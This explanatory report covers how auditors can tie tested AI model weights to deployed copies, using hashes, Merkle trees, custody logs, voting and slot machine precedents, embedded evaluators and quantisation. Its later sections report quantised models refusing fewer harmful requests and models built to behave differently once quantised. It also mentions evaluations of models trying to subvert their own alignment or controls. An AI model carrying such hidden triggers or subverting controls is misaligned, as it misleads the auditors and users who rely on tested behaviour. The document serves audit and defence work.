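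Model signing defends against outsiders who replace a model on its way from an honest developer to a user. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attackers have already exploited weaknesses of this kind in the supply of open models. An audit also has to guard against a dishonest provider, which can put a valid signature on a model other than the audited one.

The auditor's signature is therefore more useful than the provider's. The Coalition for Secure AI describes signed claims of the form "model X has property P", where P could be a benchmark score, and lets parties other than the developer issue them. An auditor could sign a statement that the model with root hash R obtained certain results on a certain date. Anyone who later found that another file had the same hash would know that the results apply to it. The signature does not make the claim true, so the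 Coalition expects users to decide whom to trust and to stop trusting a signer whose claims turn out to be false.

### Merkle trees

SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, so checking even one weight against an ordinary file hash means reading the entire file. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing small blocks separately, then hashing those hashes together, level by level, until only the root hash is left. A change to any block changes the root hash.

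Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models on secure hardware, uses the example of 140 gigabytes of weights in blocks of 4 kilobytes (4,096 bytes). Dividing 140 × 10⁹ by 4,096 gives about 34.2 million blocks, the leaves of the tree. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into another 4-kilobyte block, which the program hashes in turn. Each level is therefore 128 times smaller than the one below it:

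| Level | Number of hashes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the weight blocks | 34,179,688 | 1.09 GB |
| Second level | 267,029 | 8.5 MB |
| Third level | 2,087 | 67 KB |
| Fourth level | 17 | 544 bytes |
| Root | 1 | 32 bytes |

Nearly all the storage goes to the lowest level. As a fraction of the weights, the tree takes up

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%,

which agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured.

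To check one block, a verifier hashes it, looks for the result in the corresponding block of 128 hashes, hashes that block, and continues upwards to the root. This takes five hash computations and 16 kilobytes of data from the tree. Many Merkle trees combine only two hashes at a time. For the same weights, such a tree would need 26 steps above the leaves, but only 832 bytes of hashes to check a block. It would need about twice the storage of the wider tree.

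An auditor who holds only the root hash could use the tree for spot checks. The auditor picks blocks at random, and the provider supplies each one with its path to the root. If the provider has altered 1% of the blocks, the probability that 500 random picks all miss the altered ones is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the provider has altered only one block, the picks will almost certainly miss it, and only a full check can reliably detect the change.

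The separate blocks also make hashing faster because many processors can work on them at once. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, from beginning to end takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their system, which hashes models on graphics processors, was up to 269 times as fast as a conventional baseline. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to package the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 model and build its tree. A provider has to do this only once per version.

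Two people get the same root hash only if they build the tree in the same way, with the same block size and folder layout. Tinfoil's tool first puts the files into a read-only disk image with a standard folder structure, so that anyone who runs the tool on the same public release should get the same root.

### Committing to secret weights

A provider can commit to secret weights without revealing them by publishing their root hash. Tinfoil offers this for private models. A customer builds the image and its root hash from the secret weights, and users can check that the hash stays the same over time. Tying that hash to the weights a server loads is a separate step that relies on hardware.

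The commitment does not show that the weights belong to a good model, or even to a model, because a provider could commit to 140 gigabytes of random numbers.

Outsiders can use published root hashes to tell whether two releases are identical. If a company announces an upgraded model but the hash is unchanged, any upgrade was to something other than the files. Anyone who obtains a leaked copy can also use the published hash to confirm that it is genuine.

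Publishing a full manifest reveals more than publishing only its root hash. If the manifest has a hash for every layer, outsiders can see which layers the provider retrained. If it has hashes for pieces of a fixed size, their number gives the approximate size of the model, and McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, note that even the size can be highly sensitive. The configuration file is a particular risk because it is short and fairly predictable. An outsider who sees its hash could try plausible numbers of layers and other settings until one combination matches. To prevent this, a provider can publish only the root, which also depends on the weights and so can't be guessed this way.

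To hide even whether two releases are identical, the provider can choose a secret random string r, publish H(r ‖ R) instead of the root hash R, and give r and R to the auditor. If the provider uses a new string for each release, outsiders can no longer tell whether the model has changed. Detecting such changes is the main reason most users want the hash.

### The copy that the auditor tested

The auditor must hash the same copy of the checkpoint that it evaluates, or the hash is not evidence of what was audited. The simplest way is to load the files onto a machine the auditor controls, hash them, run the tests from that copy, and then hash the files again.

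Leading AI companies fear leaks, so they rarely let auditors hold the weight files. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given METR access to what METR calls the final checkpoint through an API, which lets programs send prompts and receive answers. METR could record every answer but could not hash the weights because it did not have the file.

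If OpenAI had also sent METR a hash, it would have committed to a particular file and could not have named a different one later without contradicting itself. That commitment would be useful if an inspector ever got access to the servers. But the hash would not have shown that the answers METR received came from that file, and they could have come from another model.

More testing over the API doesn't prove that the deployed weights match the audited ones. *Trust from afar*, a paper on checking remote models by sending them test questions, concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out that a provider is switching models during the audit. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a checkpoint over an API at least a week before release. The checkpoint should be "extremely similar" to the released model, but the paper acknowledges that this is difficult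 to verify.

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* for general-purpose models has the same gap. Its entry for a model's authenticity suggests a secure hash if the provider distributes the files, or a web address if the provider offers the model as a service. A web address, like a model's public name, can stay the same when the provider changes the model.

An auditor can sometimes test a hashed copy without being able to take it away. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who write for Tinfoil, describe a "clean room" on secure hardware where the company supplies its weights and the auditor supplies the tests. The hardware signs a record of what ran, and the auditor leaves with only the results. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried this with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion weights. The secure mode made the model about 33% slower when tools for looking inside it were attached, and about 7% slower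 in normal use. The larger slowdown seems acceptable for a test that runs only occasionally.

Auditors who work inside the company could also record the hash. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Such a team could produce a meaningful hash if it can run its own hashing tool on the model files its test server uses and confirm that the server loaded those files. If it can only look up the hash in the company's records, it still has to trust the company.

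## Chain of custody and inspection of deployed software

A hash match can tie a file to an audit only if someone recorded where the hashed file came from and who hashed it. Police evidence units keep such a record, called the chain of custody, for every item they hold.

### What a custody record adds to a hash

NIST's guidance for these units, *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), recommends keeping a record of the data's original source and how the police created or received it. The record should also have an entry for each later transfer. The police should hash the data as close to the time of collection as possible and store the hash where the examiner can't change it, such as on a separate computer system, on paper, or in an email that nobody with access to the evidence can alter.

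Guttman and colleagues list four weaknesses in a chain of custody:

- Someone changes the evidence before anyone hashes it.
- Someone changes the evidence, hashes it again and overwrites the stored hash.
- Someone uses MD5 or SHA-1 to make two versions with the same hash.
- The evidence or the hashes change by accident.

In a criminal case, a change before hashing is especially serious, because the court wants to know what was on the disk when the police found it. Such a change matters less to an AI auditor, because the provider may alter the model freely before hashing as long as the auditor hashes the copy it tests and the provider then releases that copy. The auditor has more reason to worry about what happens after hashing, including the provider rewriting the stored hash.

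Guttman and colleagues suggest hash chains as protection against rewriting. In one common design, the record keeper hashes each new entry together with the previous result:

cₖ = H(cₖ₋₁ ‖ entryₖ)

If someone edits entry 3 of a 50-entry log, every hash from c₃ to c₅₀ changes, so an auditor who has kept only c₅₀ can detect the edit. Someone outside the provider must keep that value, because a provider with the only copy of the log could edit entry 3 and recompute the hashes in well under a second.

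The custody record is also useful when two hashes don't match. Examiners first look for an undamaged backup, and if they hashed the file in blocks, they can tell which parts are suspect. Without a backup, they use the custody record and the security of the remaining copy to judge whether someone changed the file on purpose. Sometimes nobody changed the file, and the two parties hashed slightly different versions, one with a header and one without.

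### Certifying a copy under Rule 902(14)

A party that offers a copy of a disk or phone as evidence in a US federal court has to show that the copy is authentic. The party used to have to call the person who made the copy as a witness. Since 1 December 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) has allowed a "qualified person" to certify the copy in writing instead, based on "a process of digital identification". The party must give the other side reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the certificate and the exhibit.

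*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a robbery suspect's phone. Smith, a technician in San Diego, copies the phone, checks the hash and sends the copy to Jones in Atlanta, who finds incriminating text messages. The government would normally have to call both of them, but the rule lets Smith send a certificate instead, so only Jones has to testify unless the defence disputes the copy in time.

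In a note accompanying the rule, quoted by LexBlog, the committee that drafted it explained that a copy is not identical to the original if their hashes differ, and that it is "highly improbable" that the two differ if their hashes match. The second claim is rightly weaker, since two different files could in principle share a hash. *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* reports that the committee also allowed for methods other than hashing as technology develops.

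A certificate establishes only that a copy is authentic. A defendant can still argue that someone else wrote the copied messages or that they are hearsay. Similarly, a certificate for a checkpoint could establish that a file is the audited one, but not that the deployed system used that file to answer users.

File conversion also complicates hash verification in court. Above the Law (2018) points out that most parties produce a "near-native" version of a document instead of the original file, and this version has a different hash. A provider that serves quantised weights has much the same problem, because quantisation changes the hash of the weights.

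### A custody record for a checkpoint

An auditor could keep a similar record for a model. The example below is invented, with A and B standing for full SHA-256 values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Checkpoint 182000: 40 weight files, configuration, tokenizer and chat template; 800 GB |
| Source | Provider's training storage; the provider's engineer made the copy while the auditor watched |
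| Hash | A, computed from a manifest of all the files |
| Tool | Auditor's own program, version 2.3; readme left out |
| Storage of the hash | Auditor's office, with a second copy at a law firm |
| Access during the tests | Two auditors and one provider engineer; login records attached |
| Tests | Cyberattack and biology evaluations; hash of the results file attached |
| Permitted changes | Conversion to eight-bit weights |

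A log then follows the files from the evaluation to the release:

| Date | Event | Who had control | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Engineer copies the checkpoint to the test machine; auditor hashes it | Both | A |
| 2–13 March | Auditor runs the tests and then hashes the files again | Auditor | A |
| 14–19 March | Files stay on the provider's premises | Provider | none taken |
| 20 March | Auditor hashes the files, then runs the conversion and hashes the result | Both | A, then B |
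| 27 March | Provider releases the model; auditor hashes the file in release storage | Provider | B |

The provider had sole access to the files for six days in the middle of March. This did no harm, because the match on 20 March showed that the files that went into the conversion were still the tested ones. If the auditor had first come back on 27 March, it would have found hash B with nothing to connect it to hash A. The log also ends at release storage, so it cannot show what the servers loaded.

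Some audits would need several such records. For its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version from OpenAI, the latter presumably with fewer safeguards. If the two had different weights, each result would have to be recorded with the hash of the version that was tested.

Evaluation reports don't usually go into this much detail. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports identify the tested system by its model, reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and harness (the software through which the model carries out a task). The list does not include a hash. A hash would add only one line to a report, but the evaluator would need access to the files to compute it.

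### Why weights are hard to keep in custody

Guttman and colleagues advise the police to keep evidence files on a system with individual logins, a log of every access and no internet connection. A provider can't keep weights this way while using them to answer users, and it makes new copies of them whenever it adds or restarts a server. Nobody could sign for each copy by hand, so the provider's own software would have to write the log, and the auditor would have to trust that software.

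Guttman and colleagues note that courts' traditional preference for an original document over a copy makes no sense for digital copies with matching hashes. An auditor therefore doesn't need to follow any particular copy of the weights. The auditor does need a complete list of the copies in use, and hashing the known copies can't show that the list is complete.

Police can also return a phone to its owner and keep the forensic image, whereas AI companies rarely let an auditor keep the weights. One compromise would be to deposit an encrypted copy with a third party. Guttman and colleagues suggest splitting the key to seized cryptocurrency between two parties so that neither can use it alone. If the provider and the auditor split the key to the deposited weights in the same way, they could decrypt the copy together in a later dispute and repeat the tests.

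### Voting machines

Voting machine regulators have a problem closer to the AI auditor's, because a laboratory approves the software but other people own and operate the machines that run it.

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems, although each state decides whether to require this. A test laboratory reviews the source code, then makes a "trusted build" by compiling the reviewed code under controlled conditions and recording the hashes. The laboratory therefore doesn't have to take the manufacturer's word that the program came from that code. The EAC's certification manual also requires the manufacturer to supply tools that let officials show that a machine in use still has the certified software.

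A machine with altered software could misreport what it is running. The federal voting system guidelines of 2005 therefore call for a read-only external interface through which officials can inspect the software, preferably without relying on any program installed on the machine. An AI server would need something similar to prevent its operating system from giving an inspector the wrong bytes.

State and local officials are responsible for the checks, which they typically make when a machine arrives or receives new software. Some repeat them around elections, but there is no national schedule. The EAC inspects machines in use only when the state or local authority invites or permits it.

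Certification did not always prevent vendors from installing different software. In 2003, a review by California's Secretary of State found that the vendor Diebold had installed uncertified software in all 17 counties that used its voting machines. The state learned of this only by inspecting the software the counties were running.

The hash check can also fail. Brian Mechler, who examines voting systems for the Texas Secretary of State, reported in 2020 that staff from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US vendor, had been running the company's hash check in place of local officials. He also found that the comparison script could report a match when the file of trusted hashes was missing, in which case an altered machine would have passed. Anyone who writes a similar tool for weights should test it with the reference file removed, as well as with a modified checkpoint.

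### Slot machines

Nevada's technical standards for slot machines go further than the voting rules. For machines that store their programs on rewritable media, they have long required the following:

- The machine verifies that its programs are authentic copies of the approved ones, with an error rate below 1 in 10³⁸, and refuses to run any that fail. A 128-bit hash just meets this limit, because 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸.
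- The machine searches the unused parts of its storage for programs that should not be there.
- It keeps a record of at least the last ten changes to its software, with dates and reasons.
- An inspector can connect to a port and authenticate every component within 20 minutes. The program that reports the results is on a chip that nobody can rewrite in place, and the inspector can check this chip separately.

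A search like the one for unapproved programs could also find a second set of weights that a provider keeps in another folder, though this search would be much harder on a cluster with petabytes of legitimate data. GLI-11, a standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International that many other regulators use, also requires that an outside party be able to verify a machine's software independently.

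The machine runs some of these checks itself, and state agents also inspect it. Federal minimum standards for tribal casinos have called for people independent of the slot department to test a sample of machines at least once a year.

In 1989, Nevada regulators discovered that American Coin, a company that ran slot machines across the state, had programmed some of them to withhold top jackpots. A few years later, they found that Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, had been rigging machines. Harris reportedly altered the board's testing equipment so that inspecting a machine installed the rigged code. A hash check likewise depends on the honesty of whoever controls the checking tool, even when that is the regulator.

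Approved software can have faults. In 2014, members of a Russian group won money from slot machines in St. Louis because they had worked out how an older model generated its random numbers. They had not modified the machines, so every hash would have matched.

Casino inspections work largely because a casino needs a licence, which lets the state enter, test a machine and take it out of service. AI providers generally need no licence to run a model, so an auditor's access depends mostly on what the provider agrees to.

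### Auditors inside AI companies

That access has grown in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

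Earlier reviews relied much more on what the company chose to provide. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers increased METR's confidence in the results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether the tested and released weights are the same, but would still be relying on the company's answer.

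The team at Anthropic may well be able to compare the hashes itself, but the arrangement does not appear to require this, and METR has been working on other questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a reply to a British parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

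Such redactions would be less of a problem for a hash comparison. Anthropic's stated reason for them was that the evidence could help other AI developers, but a hash contains no usable information about how a company trains its models. METR could report that two hashes matched, or even publish the hash itself, and keep everything else confidential.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, which have different tasks:

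- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
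- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors can access checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems where their task requires it. But the initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). None of the four tasks, as described, includes checking which weights the public service runs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

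One of Apollo's conditions is that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that the released weights were the ones Apollo had tested, Apollo could not report this on the engineer's word alone. A hash comparison that Apollo ran itself would be independent evidence, at least about the files.

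Auditors have good reason to test checkpoints earlier than the released model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint is too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release. But the earlier auditors start, the more of their results will concern checkpoints that never reach the public, so someone has to record which checkpoint each result belongs to and what training came between that checkpoint and the release.

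Close contact with a company may also affect an auditor's judgement. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law whom Krywko interviewed, called embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A hash comparison is less open to this influence than a judgement about risk, because a second auditor can repeat it on the same files and should get the same value.

### What the law requires

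In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a voluntary pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this claim plausible. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge does not require comparing the deployed weights with the evaluated ones.

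California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify the claims. Yet the law does not require a company to hire an auditor or to prove that it released the model it had assessed. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that published a safety result for one set of weights and knowingly deployed another might break the law, but someone would have to discover the substitution before the law could be enforced.

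Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to report risk assessments of their most advanced models to the European Commission's AI Office, update the reports after significant changes and, in many cases, bring in external evaluators. These commitments do not require them to compare the evaluated weights with the deployed ones.

The code's security measures include an internal register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. The register is meant to prevent theft, but an auditor could also use it to find the copies it needs to hash. The Commission also has the power under the AI Act to demand access to a model to evaluate it. It could perhaps use this power to ask for the hashes, though the Act does not require it to.

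## How weights change between the audited file and the serving copy

The serving copy of a model rarely has the same bytes as the checkpoint it came from. In the invented custody log, a single conversion changed the hash from A to B, but a real deployment usually involves several steps. Some steps change the values of the weights, which can change how the model behaves, while others only rearrange how the same values are stored.

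### From checkpoint to running servers

Not every provider takes all of these steps, and the order varies.

| Step | Values of the weights | Reversible? | Same bytes when repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of number format | Same if the new format can hold them, otherwise rounded | Only if nothing was rounded | Usually, with the same converter |
| Merging an adapter | Change | Only approximately | Usually, with the same software and hardware |
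| Quantisation | Change | No | Only with the same recipe, calibration data and software build |
| Splitting across chips | Same | Yes, for anyone who knows the layout | Yes, with the same software and number of chips |
| Rearrangement for fast arithmetic | Same | Yes, for anyone who knows the layout | Yes, with the same software and type of chip |
| Copying to more servers | Same | Nothing to reverse | Yes |

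Developers often store trained weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but only two or three significant digits. Converting BF16 weights to a 32-bit format preserves every value exactly. FP16, also a 16-bit format, has more digits but a narrower range, so converting BF16 weights to FP16 rounds very small ones. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, repeated a BF16-to-FP16 conversion for one model and got exactly the file that someone else had published. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata, so the tensor hashes would have matched but the file hash would not.

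An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model. In the most common design, LoRA, training leaves a weight matrix W alone and learns two narrow matrices, A and B. The model then computes with

W′ = W + cBA,

where c is a fixed number. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter 16 columns wide adds less than 1% to the number of weights. The provider can merge the adapter by calculating W′ once and saving the result.

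Subtracting cBA afterwards does not reliably restore W because of rounding. Suppose one weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003. The nearest BF16 value to 1.003 is 1, so merging leaves the weight at 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996.

The provider can also keep the adapter in a separate file and apply it while the model runs. The base weights file then still matches the audited hash, even though the model behaves differently. An auditor's manifest therefore has to list every adapter in use, or state that there are none.

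Splitting and rearranging the weights doesn't change any values, but it makes hashes harder to compare. For example, the file stores a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) as 1, 2, 3, 4. If two chips take one column each, one holds 1, 3 and the other holds 2, 4, and neither sequence appears in the file. The software that loads the weights may also join several matrices, pad them with zeros or interleave their values so that the chip can read them faster. As with a RAID array, the auditor has to put the values back in order before comparing hashes.

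Copying the finished weights to more servers is the easiest step to check, although the servers may not all switch over at once. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from training, in which the servers that generated practice answers picked up new weights at different times. The servers could therefore be running different versions, and a single long task could span several versions.

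### Why nobody can reverse quantisation

Quantisation divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds the result to a whole number q:

q = round(w / s), limited to the range that the format allows.

A signed four-bit format allows whole numbers from −8 to 7. The server later recovers an approximate weight by multiplying s by q.

With a fixed scale of 0.1, the weights (0.12, 0.27) become (1.2, 2.7) after division and (1, 3) after rounding. The weights (0.08, 0.31) become (0.8, 3.1) and then (1, 3) as well. The server reads both back as (0.1, 0.3). The two quantised files are identical, so they have the same hash under any hash function, and the hash cannot show which original the file came from. BF16 has 205 values between 0.05 and 0.15, all of which become 1, and more than 10,000 pairs of BF16 weights become (1, 3).

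If converting the audited checkpoint produces exactly the file that the provider serves, the served values are right, even if the provider started from a different file. An auditor can't work back from the served file's hash to the checkpoint, so they must convert the audited file, hash the result and compare the two hashes.

Real formats split the weights into small blocks and store a scale for each block, rather than using one fixed scale. Beam's four-bit copy, in the NVFP4 format, stores an eight-bit scale for every 16 weights, which brings the size to about 4.5 bits per weight. The simplest rule for choosing a scale is to divide the largest weight in the block by the largest whole number allowed. If the largest weight in the example were 0.70, dividing by 7 would give the scale of 0.1, and the smaller weights could still vary slightly without changing the file.

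More careful converters run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and choose the scales that disturb its calculations least. Reflection AI used 1,000 long sessions, mostly of software engineering, and the process took about six hours on eight chips. Not every format needs calibration. Kurtic and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, converted weights to an eight-bit format called FP8 by simple rounding, but found that calibrating a four-bit format on random tokens made the model less accurate.

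Providers accept the loss of precision because it saves a lot of hardware. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which takes up 140 gigabytes in BF16 and needs at least two 80-gigabyte chips. At four bits per weight it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one. At the same speed per user, the four-bit Beam on four chips produced six times as much text per chip as the BF16 version on eight.

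Some software quantises the weights only as it loads them. The file on disk is still the audited one, so its hash matches, but the values in memory are different and no file contains them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, warns that "FP8" can refer to load-time quantisation, a compressed cache or eight-bit arithmetic, and that these are not interchangeable.

### Effects on capability

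Eight-bit copies usually score about as well as the originals. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares an FP8 copy with its BF16 original on 32 benchmarks and reports that the FP8 copy scored 0.06 percentage points higher on average, which is presumably noise. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, reports that the FP8 copy of the 32-billion-weight model matched its original, while the FP8 copy of the 7-billion-weight model scored 1.2 points lower than its original.

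Storing weights in four bits lowers scores a little more. The K2-Horizon models lost 1.1 points at 32 billion weights and 0.6 at 375 billion. Beam lost an average of 0.45 points over 22 benchmarks. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the four-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.8 points on school mathematics but only 1.3 on general knowledge, so an auditor who had repeated only the knowledge test would have underestimated the loss.

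Models with similar scores can still behave differently. The four-bit Beam's most likely next token differed from the original's at about 3% of positions in long sessions that Reflection AI had kept out of the calibration data.

### Effects on safety

Safety results vary much more, at least for small models. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using models of up to about 7 billion weights. Eleven used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular four-bit methods. In seven of those eleven, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original, but the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points.

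*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found a similar split in Qwen3-4B. At four bits, the model followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before but complied with deceptive requests more often. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights on medical questions and harmful medical requests.

| Model at four bits | Capability or text quality | Safety | Source |
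|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (501 billion) | −0.45 points, mean of 22 benchmarks | Refusals of harmful requests −0.4 points | Reflection AI |
| Qwen3-4B | Instruction-following −1.0 points | Compliance with deceptive requests +11.0 points | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Meditron-7B | No change on two medical exams | Refusals of harmful medical requests −2.9 points | Twagirayezu and Mitra |
| Mistral 7B (GPTQ) | Text quality −0.3 points | Refusals of harmful requests −12.3 points | Kadadekar |
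| Llama 3.2 1B (GPTQ) | Text quality +8.5 points | Refusals of harmful requests −68.2 points | Kadadekar |

Some of these figures look worse in the papers than they are. Twagirayezu and Mitra describe the change in Meditron-7B as a 28.3% loss of safety, but the original refused only 10.2% of the requests, so the drop is about 13 of 450 requests. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at four bits. By their measure of repetition, 42% of its answers were incoherent, so part of the rise may come from garbled answers that the judge counted as compliance.

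Results at eight bits are more reassuring. Kadadekar found no eight-bit copy in which refusals collapsed while quality held, and Beam's refusal rate was 89.7% in FP8 and 88.9% in BF16. Not every small model gets worse at lower precision. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave 500 prompts to copies of Llama 3.1 8B and counted 11 toxic answers at eight bits, 12 at four and 10 at two.

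It is unclear why Beam held up so well at four bits. It is far larger than the other models in the table, and Reflection AI calibrated it carefully and quantised only its experts, leaving the other weights in BF16. None of these studies varied size and quantisation method separately within one family of large models, so an auditor can't assume that other large models will keep their safeguards.

Providers can also quantise the cache, the working memory that holds a model's intermediate results for the conversation so far. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of harmful requests with the full cache, 65.0% with a four-bit cache and 34.7% with a two-bit cache. The weights did not change, so their hash would have matched in all three cases.

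Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves differently after quantisation.

### Auditing the converted file

Because of these results, an auditor shouldn't assume that a finding about the original checkpoint also holds for its quantised copy. The most direct remedy is to audit the converted file and record its hash. Nobody then has to vouch for the conversion, and the tests have a chance of catching a model that someone built to behave differently once quantised.

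The drawback is the number of tests. Reflection AI released Beam in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, and a provider with several types of chip may need still more versions. An auditor could run the full evaluation on the most widely used copy and a shorter set of safety tests on the others. Kadadekar proposes a screen that requires even less testing, which checks for changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all ten copies whose refusals had dropped without an obvious loss of quality, and cleared 23 of the 45 copies tested. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same 45 copies, so it may do worse on new ones.

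If the software quantises the weights at load time, there is no converted file to hash. The auditor would have to test the running model and record the hash of the original file together with the exact software and settings.

### Repeating the conversion

The auditor can also convert the audited checkpoint independently and compare the result with the provider's file. This works only if the conversion produces the same bytes every time. Liu and Tsai studied how often outsiders could get identical bytes.

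Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in the GGUF file format, 198 contained weight files. For 148 of those 198, a third party could obtain the full-precision weights and any calibration data. None recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings the publisher used for the conversion, and GGUF has no field for them.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they succeeded with one. They were missing two things:

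- **The full recipe.** The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a particular four-bit format, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision without mentioning it on the model's page.
- **A compiler setting.** It determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

The compiler setting matters because it affects whether the processor rounds after each operation or only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. If the processor rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Differences like this occasionally make the converter choose a different scale for a block, which changes the stored weights.

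With both pieces of information, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another. Two of the failures on the second processor involved blocks containing only zeros, which the two processors stored as different bytes with the same numerical value. Making the processor round twice removed most of the other differences and had almost no effect on quality. In a test on one model, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 10.750 instead of 10.744.

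Calibration was harder to repeat. When Liu and Tsai reran the published calibration text through one of the models, none of the 186 sets of statistics matched the publisher's exactly. Using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A provider therefore has to keep the original statistics and give the auditor a hash of them. Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever converts a model sign a manifest covering the source weights, recipe, calibration statistics and build environment, along with the tokenizer and other non-weight parts.

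All of this concerns conversion on ordinary processors. Large providers often quantise on graphics processors, which Liu and Tsai did not test and which may not produce the same bytes each time. An auditor inside the company would have time to repeat a six-hour conversion like Beam's, but a mismatch would mean little unless the provider had first shown that two of its own runs produced identical files.

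### Conversion by a trusted party

If the conversion isn't repeatable, someone other than the provider can do it and record the hashes before and after, as the auditor did in the custody log. Voting-machine laboratories make their trusted builds for the same reason. Schnabl and colleagues propose quantising the model inside a TEE, which would then publish a signed statement linking the two hashes.

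The record shows that one file came from the other, but not that they behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could audit the quantised copy and deploy the full model, treating the audit as a valid approximation. Given the safety results above, this is risky whichever of the two files is audited. A trusted conversion is more useful when the auditor has tested both files, or has at least run a short set of safety tests on the one users will get.

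### Fine-tuning after the audit

If a provider continues training the model after the audit, nobody can reproduce the new weights by running a quick conversion on the old ones. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) instead looks in the weights for statistical signs that one model descends from another. Such signs could support a claim that the deployed model started as the audited one, but they would not show how later training changed it.

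Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose a much more complete record. Their system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a secret model on their data:

1. The provider publishes the hash of the base model.
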